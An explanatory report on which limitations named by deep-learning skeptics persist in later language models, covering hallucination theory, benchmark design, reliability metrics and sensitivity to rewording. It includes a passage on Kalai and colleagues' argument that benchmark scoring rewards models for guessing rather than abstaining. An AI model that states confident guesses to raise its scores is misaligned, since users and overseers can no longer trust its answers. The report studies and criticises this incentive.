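# Limitations named by deep learning skeptics that persisted into later models

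## What did the skeptics say deep learning could not do?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. From 2012 onwards it became the main method for speech recognition, image recognition and much of machine translation, and today's chatbots use it too. It has had critics throughout. Between roughly 2016 and 2023, several psychologists and computer scientists published lists of things they thought deep learning could not do, or could not do without help from other methods, and some of them expected progress to stall soon.

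Some of the limitations on those lists no longer hold. Others still describe the models of late 2026, which state invented facts, change their answers when a question is reworded, lose track of what they are doing on long tasks, fail under deliberate attack, do worse on material unlike their training data, and need far more data than a person does. Looking only at the limitations that persisted would make the critics seem more accurate than they were, so the full list comes first.

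### From image classifiers to agents

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. An input such as a photograph enters as numbers, each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives an output, such as the label "dog". The word "deep" refers only to the number of layers. A new network has arbitrary weights, so it produces nonsense until it is trained. For each example in the training data, the back-propagation algorithm computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network holds a mapping from inputs to outputs that no person wrote down, and researchers hope it also works for new inputs. They check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that they can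 also use to compare systems.

The early critics were writing mostly about image classifiers. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) describes the 2012 network that started the boom, which had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units. It learned from about a million labeled pictures to sort images into roughly a thousand categories, and it could only output one of those categories. The other systems they criticized played games and learned from the score instead of from labels.

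Language models changed the task to predicting text. Since the next word of any document is itself the right answer, nobody has to label the training data. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) traces the series of language models that the company OpenAI built. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, nearly three thousand times as many as the 2012 classifier. It could attempt translation or question answering without further training if the prompt included a few examples, but it only continued text. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI added training on human feedback so that the model would follow instructions and hold a conversation. Reasoning models and agents came next. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, while agents are language models that use tools such as web search over many steps towards a goal. The amount of text a model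 could take in at once grew from 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3 to about a million for GPT-5.4.

A product of this kind combines a network with search, tools and sometimes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower one. Afridi and colleagues remark that the model and the deployed system have become hard to tell apart. This makes it harder to judge the skeptics, because a search engine may compensate for a weakness in the network, so that the product no longer shows it even though the skeptics were right about the network.

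### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, built his case on an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, using numbers written in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. All the training examples were even numbers. The networks correctly copied even numbers, including some that were not in the training set, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, they returned 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the output unit for that digit was never supposed to switch on during training. A person would see from the examples that the task was to copy the input, but the networks had learned a function that matched copying only on even numbers. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate among their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them, and he saw many of his other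 concerns as extensions of this one.

| Concern | What Marcus had in mind | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data hunger | Networks need thousands to billions of examples, while a person learns "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from one definition | Persisted in training, though a definition in the prompt now suffices for a new word |
| 2. Shallow learning, little transfer | A player trained on the Atari game Breakout failed after researchers moved the paddle | Weakened: one model now does many tasks, but close variants of a question still trip it |
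| 3. Hierarchical structure | Networks treat a sentence as a flat string and mishandle clauses inside clauses | Fell, as a practical failure |
| 4. Open-ended inference | Systems found answers that a passage stated, and missed what it only implied | Weakened |
| 5. Opacity | Nobody can read off from millions of weights why a network gave its answer | Persisted, with far more weights |
| 6. No prior knowledge | Networks learn each task from its own data set and bring no general knowledge to it | Fell for everyday knowledge, which training on text supplies |
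| 7. Causation and correlation | A network learns that height and vocabulary rise together, but not that growing up drives both | Weakened, with dispute over what models represent |
| 8. A stable world | Systems fitted to the past fail when the world changes, as Google Flu Trends did in the 2013 flu season | Persisted in the trained network; search tools soften it |
| 9. Untrustworthy answers | Networks do well on most inputs and are easy to fool on others, such as a 3D-printed turtle that passes for a rifle | Persisted |
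| 10. Hard to engineer with | Systems work in limited circumstances, with no guarantee for new ones | Weakened: many working products, still no guarantees |

Two of the ten limits were overcome, four weakened and four persisted, though several could reasonably be classified differently. Marcus's description of the architecture still holds, since nobody built sentence trees into language models. But models learned to handle hierarchical structure without the trees he thought they needed. Computer programs consist of nested structures, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest. The evidence supports Marcus on the trustworthiness of answers. Afridi and colleagues count hallucination (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) and sensitivity to the wording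 of prompts among the limits that remain from GPT-3 through GPT-5.

Two of today's best-known complaints, that models invent facts and that agents lose their way on long tasks, do not appear in their present form among Marcus's ten concerns. Image classifiers do not make statements, and in 2018 no agent could attempt a task lasting several hours. Marcus's ninth concern is the closest precursor to both complaints.

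Marcus's commonsense questions, which he took from an earlier article with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, are the clearest examples of limitations that later models overcame. One asks whether a pin pushed into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin, another whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and a third whether Prince William or his baby son George is taller. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on such problems. In 2015 he and Davis had gone further and called such inferences "far beyond anything in artificial intelligence", a remark that *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes. A current chat model answers all three questions correctly, as readers can check by asking one.

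Similar questions are better documented. In January 2020 Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, had failed. One asked for the total after someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another; GPT-2 answered five. Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave nine of these prompts word for word to an advanced version of GPT-3. He also tried a similar prompt for each, in case OpenAI had hand-coded the answers. By his count the model got between five and seven right. He then tried six prompts that Marcus and Davis had used against the original GPT-3 in August 2020, and gave the newer version four and a half out of six. The exact scores deserve little weight, because Alexander did the marking himself and was openly sympathetic to some of the wrong answers, but the later models clearly did better.

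### The critique from cognitive science

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) overlaps with Marcus on data, causation, transfer and prior knowledge, but starts from what is known about children. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid (intuitive physics) and expect other people to have goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). People also build causal models that explain what they see, assemble new concepts out of old parts (compositionality), and use earlier tasks to learn later ones faster (learning-to-learn). The neural networks of the time had few of these ingredients, and the paper describes them as recognising patterns rather than building models of the world as people do.

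A person can learn to recognise a new handwritten character from a single example, and can then draw new versions of it or break it into strokes. MNIST, the standard benchmark for digit recognition, gives a network 6,000 training images of each digit. Networks had come close to human accuracy on MNIST. Lake and colleagues did not dispute those scores, but argued that people and networks can score equally well and still learn in very different ways.

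The other challenge was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network, the DQN, trained on about 924 hours of play, while the professional gamer DeepMind used for comparison had about two. In a controlled test, the network scored less than 10% of the human level. Improved versions reached 83% and then 96% of the gamer's score, but the version with a published learning curve scored below 3.5% after two hours of experience, not far above random play at about 1.5%. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert video and matched or beat the professional within twenty minutes of practice. People could also pursue a new goal immediately, such as finishing as close as possible to 300 points without going over, while the DQN would have needed retraining.

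A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player has years of experience with objects, games and goals, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and the problem is how to give a machine that kind of background. They left the method open, suggesting that engineers might build more structure into networks or that networks might learn it from earlier related tasks. Language models largely took the second approach, with text as the earlier experience, so the paper has aged better than the summary "neural networks can't do this" would suggest.

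### Diagnoses, stall forecasts and ceiling claims

The skeptics made several kinds of claims, and each kind has to be tested with different evidence. Some were diagnoses, meaning claims that deep learning systems have a particular weakness for a particular reason. Marcus, for example, explained the error f(15) = 14 by saying that the networks fail on odd numbers because odd numbers lie outside their training space. Anyone can test a diagnosis by running a system on the relevant inputs.

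A stall forecast is a claim that progress will slow sharply or stop within some period. Marcus made a hedged one in the same paper, suggesting that deep learning might be close to a wall. Settling such a claim requires measurements of progress over the years that followed, and a list of errors is not enough.

Ceiling claims set no date and hold that deep learning can never reach some level of ability. Marcus argued that the field needs other techniques alongside deep learning to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems. He did not want to abandon deep learning, which he called one tool among many. Only a system that reaches the level can refute a ceiling claim, and even then the claim's defenders can ask whether a network with a search engine and a code interpreter attached counts as deep learning alone.

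A skeptic can be right about what a system lacks and wrong about how it will develop. Lake and colleagues described at length what the networks of the time lacked, but they expected future networks to look very different and thought these might well acquire the missing abilities.

### What it means for a limitation to persist

"It still does that" can mean at least three things. The simplest is that the failure rate has not changed. Marcus came close to saying this in 2018 about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network err. He wrote that researchers had reported them in 2013 and that four years of active work had produced no robust solution.

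In other cases, the error rate has dropped but is still too high to ignore for some uses. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, asked 18 recent models elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The remaining errors matter little to someone chatting about a photograph, but a firm that runs a thousand such checks a day without supervision would get 20 to 40 wrong answers daily.

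The last possibility is that models pass the old test but fail a harder one in the same way. Alexander describes the resulting cycle with some impatience. A critic finds trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model does them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones. His complaint is fair, because a critic who can always choose a harder test can never be proven wrong. He also concedes that his retests do not prove Marcus wrong, since a real deficit could remain even after models pass every particular example of it. It helps to check whether people also find the new test hard. If they do, the model's failure shows little more than the test's difficulty, but if they still find it easy, the failure continues to support the critic's diagnosis.

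### Benchmarks made from failures

Much of the evidence for persisting limits comes from benchmarks that include only questions models got wrong. The best-known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from early 2025. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the models failed to answer about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submitted questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored 2.7%, but this way of choosing questions had made a low score very likely. By February 2026 the best score had reached 48.4%.

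A benchmark built from a model's failures shows that those failures exist, but not how often users will meet them. Suppose a model answers 99% of a million everyday questions correctly and always misses the same 10,000. If a researcher makes a benchmark from 500 of the misses, the model scores zero on it, while its users still get correct answers 99% of the time. The benchmark may show what the failures have in common, and researchers can test later models on the same 500 questions. Estimating the failure rate requires a sample of the questions people actually ask, because the benchmark leaves out the ones the model answered correctly.

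Some filters for selecting questions are stricter than others. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, which gave each question twenty chances to qualify. If each model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the question still has about a 64% chance of being included. The exam therefore contains many questions that models usually get right, which helps explain single-attempt scores as high as 98%. It still overstates how often models fail elementary questions in general, but the size of the overstatement can't be calculated from the exam alone.

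The skeptics also selected their examples, and they have been fairly open about it. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis called his 2022 results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", though he added that they represented most of what he had run. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 tests behind Marcus and Davis's August 2020 article, and *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed responses. The failures in the article alone would suggest a much worse record. Even the full tally covers prompts that two skeptics wrote, which differ from ordinary use.

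### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

How bad a failure rate looks also depends on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Programmers had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is right. It suits work with a good verifier, such as a test suite for code, because the verifier can pick out a correct attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are right, for settings where every customer needs a correct result.

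If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  
pass^k = p^k

A model that succeeds on 99% of single attempts (p = 0.99) is almost certain to succeed at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Its chance of succeeding on all 16 (pass^16) is 0.99^16, or about 85%, so it has roughly a one in seven chance of failing at least once.

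To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task n times, count c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With eight runs and six successes, there are 28 possible pairs. Fifteen contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%; 27 contain at least one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 96%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's earlier attempt must not change the environment for a later one, so the experimenter has to reset everything between runs.

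The 85% figure holds for a single task, or for many tasks that all have the same success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against raising a benchmark's average score to the power k. For example, if a model always solves 99 of 100 tasks and never solves the other, its average and its pass^16 are both 99%. If it instead fails 1% of the time on every task, its average is still 99% but its pass^16 is 85%.

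Real models fall in between. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs per model on financial auditing tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would pass about 5% of them on all eight runs (pass^8), but it passed 44%. It passed 87% at least once (pass@8), so it never passed 13%, and its results on the other 43% varied between runs. Models with similar single-attempt scores can differ widely in consistency. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 29% and 28% of single attempts, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of tasks on all eight runs, and Kimi K3 passed none.

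## Do language models still make things up?

Asking a model the same question several times can also expose an invented fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

A model can't work out someone's birthday by reasoning. If it didn't learn the date in training, it can either guess or abstain, which means saying that it doesn't know. In the paper, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech examined why models so often guess.

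### How training produces false statements

Pretraining is a language model's initial training on text. It yields a base model, which in effect assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Post-training is any later training, such as the training on human feedback that OpenAI added for GPT-3.5. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining alone leads models to produce falsehoods, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

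Their proof compares writing valid statements with recognising them. They imagine a test, Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. The examiner looks up the probability that the model gives each item, and counts the item as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of false output then has a lower bound:

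err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it classifies wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of real text that clears the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

A model can go wrong on the test by accepting errors. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts 10% of all possible errors must generate errors at least 10% of the time. It can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements, which it rarely produces even though real text contains them. A well-calibrated model puts about as much probability below the 1/|E| threshold as real text does. Valid statements below the threshold can hold only a little of that probability (at most |V|/|E| in total), so the rest falls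 on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

For birthdays, the ratio of valid to erroneous answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also keeps the calibration gap δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its training loss just by scaling some probabilities up or down. A base model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones.

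This argument applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it uses a neural network or predicts one word at a time. Replacing the network with another kind of learner would not remove the problem, which weakens the case for blaming invented facts on deep learning in particular. Other errors, such as miscounting letters, do come from a poor model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one.

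### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many false birthdays to expect from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught many species only once, many others probably remain uncaught, and the share of single catches estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, many more are missing from it.

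If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so the lower bound is about 19% for a calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala, two of the four authors, had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without questions or abstentions.

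The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any pattern. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in the training text. More data makes some rare facts common, but new obscure facts keep appearing.

### Why post-training leaves the guesses in

Post-training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's benchmarks encourage guessing instead, because most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of a hundred questions, guessing earns about ten points and abstaining earns none. Under this scoring, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, so a developer who wants a high score will end up with a model that guesses.

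The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and the 10% guess loses 0.8 points on average. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip), so an answer that is 80% likely to be right still gains 0.2 points, while one that is 70% likely loses 0.2.

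Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and the coding test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it, since the paper reports no experiment comparing models trained under different marking schemes.

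### Is hallucination mathematically unavoidable?

Several papers claim that no language model can ever stop hallucinating. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It lists every model in some collection and every possible question, then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. The paper also proves that models fail on infinitely many questions, and extends the result to every computable language model. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a similar proof and calls the question constructed to make a particular model fail its "nemesis".

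The proof constructs the answers it counts as true, so it gives no reason to think that a model must get a drug dose or the date of a treaty wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which treats the argument as the most fundamental limit on these systems, acknowledges that it assumes a true answer that can be defined from outside the set of models. A model could also make infinitely many errors but rarely make one in practice, because the errors could all fall on prompts longer than a million words, which hardly anyone sends. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem and argues that the errors can be rare in this sense.

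Kalai and colleagues reply more simply that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered the questions it covers and said "I don't know" to everything else. Cantor's argument applies to such a program only if "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues prove doesn't apply to it either, because that bound covers calibrated base models. A model that makes no errors must have a large δ, meaning it is poorly calibrated, and post-training can cause this. GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but less closely afterwards.

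The stored-answer program is of little use. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. Some results in this literature depend on an unusual definition of a fact. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as a fact only if it is in the source of the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states a truth that Wikipedia leaves out. The proofs rule out a model that answers every question correctly, but they don't establish how often a useful model must invent an answer.

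### What the AA-Omniscience rate measures

Abstention is what the best-known figures on hallucination mostly track. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, among them law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The models answer from memory, without a search engine. The hallucination rate is

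wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

so correct answers do not enter into it at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It failed to give the right answer on 43% of the questions, and 86% of 43% is about 37%. GPT-5.5 was therefore wrong on about 37% of all questions, which is bad enough, but less than half of what a reader would take "86%" to mean. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for that Google model, and the same caution applies.

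A low rate can mislead too, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in the September 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The company's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, guards against this. It amounts to Kalai and colleagues' penalty with t = 0.5.

In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1 of the test. A trade site reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on this version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists 11% for Carbon and 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, so the trade site probably reported Argon's figure as Carbon's. Table values marked "about" are calculated from the company's other figures.

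| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 86% | about 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, answers more questions correctly than Carbon does, and would be well ahead if answers were marked only right or wrong. But it also gives roughly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon, so Carbon leads when the scoring subtracts a point for each one.

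The two versions use different sets of questions, so Argon's 4% is not directly comparable with the lowest rate in April, which was 17% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, by removing questions that no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower on it. The effect on the hallucination rate is harder to predict, because a model's rate changes only when the removed questions include ones it got wrong or skipped. Artificial Analysis also switched to a new grading model in August 2026, though it reports that this moved most models by less than a point on its overall index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

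The net scores do show a rise across versions of the test. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that just four of 40 models had a positive score, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. A year later, Carbon scored 54. The change of questions cannot explain the rise, because the new version lowers most scores. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain it, because across 86 models the average net scores on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

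Google's rates changed so much between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon that the change of version probably doesn't explain all of it. That fits the view that developers can train models to abstain, although the scores don't show how Google did it. Scoring has begun to change as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. If a model gets 60% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess raises that part of the index only if it is more than about 59% likely to be right.

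### Real citations and unsupported claims

Short questions with one correct answer are a small part of what people ask. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in conversation. They wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Except in the programming conversations, the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim.

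A citation can fail because the source does not exist or its identifying details are wrong, which Fan and colleagues call a reference failure. If the source exists but does not support the claim, the failure is one of content grounding. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and wrote that the test covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time, so a reader who checked only that it exists would miss the error.

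To catch such errors, Fan and colleagues built an automatic judge that splits an answer into individual claims, searches the web for each cited source, and reads the full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if either the reference or the content fails its check. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had also marked, the judge agreed with the students' joint verdict 97% of the time on references and 88% on content. The students agreed with each other 94% of the time on references and 93% on content, so the content figures are somewhat less certain.

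Search made a large difference overall, though not everywhere. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, averaged over the three turns.

| Domain | Opus 4.5 alone | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) alone | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
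| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

With search, the rates rose slightly for Opus 4.5 in programming and GPT-5.2 in law, by amounts that could be due to chance. The averages also combine two different measures. In the first three domains, the rate is the share of sampled claims that failed. In programming, it is the share of answers with at least one invented package, import or function call.

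On the research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still lacked support in the source it cited. With search, GPT-5.2 had a reference failure rate of 6.4%, and 51.6% of its claims lacked support in the cited source. Search engines find titles easily, but many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A later section discusses how far better retrieval and checking could close this gap.

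Depending on the model, about 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again in later ones. Error rates rose over the conversation in the three domains with citations but fell in programming, because the follow-up questions there narrowed to smaller problems. On the legal questions, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2, though not steadily, and made little difference to Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

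Fan and colleagues chose domains full of obscure detail, and their judge fails a claim that its source supports only in part, even if the claim is true. A rate of 30% therefore does not mean that 30% of what a chatbot tells people is false. But a lawyer or doctor who asks for a citation wants one that supports the whole claim, and in these fields the best system tested failed to provide one for nearly a third of the claims.

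### Where the rate is falling

Models have improved most on well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search on SimpleQA, a test whose answer key is itself probably wrong on about 3% of questions. On LongFact, which tests long answers about familiar topics, the GPT-5 family reached an error rate of about 1% without search. Summaries have improved too. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries add things the source does not contain, replaced its original test after the leading models' scores had become nearly equal.

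Language models have become more accurate in detailed claims about specialised sources, though from a much worse starting point. Without search or extended reasoning, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on HalluHard fell from 71.8% with GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 58.8% with GPT-5.2 in December. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same company.

It is less clear whether models have improved at describing a situation accurately when given all the facts. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against small artificial worlds whose true state the experimenters know. On its hardest grid-world tasks, OpenAI's older o3 had a hallucination rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gaps are small, and the comparison includes only tasks on which at least five models had hallucinated at least 20% of the time, so the results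 are weak evidence about the average task. They are still evidence against the idea that each new model hallucinates less on everything.

Language models still have the most trouble with things that are real but obscure. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about little-known artworks, rarely cited papers, and artworks and papers they had made up. Models abstained more often on the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains nothing about an invented title, but just enough about a real, obscure one for a guess to have some chance of being right.

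## Does rewording an easy question still change the answer?

Most people couldn't answer Fan and colleagues' questions about little-known artworks either. But language models also get some very easy questions wrong, and an old complaint about neural networks is that a trivial change to such a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) was an early demonstration that adding an irrelevant sentence can change a system's answer. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and answers a question about it. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence said that a quarterback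 called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A system that had answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean". Mean accuracy across sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

The 36% is close to a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried several added sentences for each question and kept the one that lowered the system's score the most. A single sentence picked at random lowered scores less, but still substantially. Unlike later tests, this experiment didn't change the wording of the questions, so it measured how easily irrelevant text distracts a system.

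### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

By 2024 the best language models solved about 95% of the problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. The problems had been public for years, so models might have seen the answers in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, tested this in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave them 50 tests of 100 problems each that required the same reasoning as the originals.

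Most models' average scores were lower on the new tests than on the original problems, and each model's score varied from test to test. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The average drop was small for the strongest models, though.

The large losses came from another version, GSM-NoOp, which added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost about 32 percentage points of accuracy on this version, and the worst-affected small model lost about 65. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was misled less often but still lost 17.5 points.

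Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised statistical objections in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*. One concerns the variation between tests. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving any problem, whatever names and numbers it contains. Its scores on tests of 100 problems will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

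√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

For a model with an 80% chance, the figure is 4 points. Some variation between the 50 tests therefore doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording, and neither does a gap of a point or two between one model's original score and its average on the new tests. The fact that most of the models moved in the same direction is stronger evidence. But the numbers in the new problems tended to be larger than those in the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, so a model that understood every problem could still lose points by multiplying incorrectly.

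Neither objection explains a loss of 32 points. The result with the irrelevant clauses can be doubted for a different reason. Details in school problems usually matter, so someone who subtracts the small kiwis may be guessing at what the teacher wanted. People make mistakes on such problems too, as a later section describes.

### Four versions of each question

The most thorough recent test is Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues published on 24 November 2026. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), defined a model's "reliability frontier" as the hardest benchmark on which it scores 100%. To find it, the paper prepared mathematics benchmarks ranging from single operations to high-school level. Humanity's First Exam applies a similar standard to everyday tasks and also requires a model to get variations of each task right.

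Kelly and colleagues collected social-media posts showing new models failing at something simple. They sorted these and other examples into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or following an instruction not to do something, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, require no special knowledge, and have "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics. The last requirement makes the exam even less representative of everyday questions.

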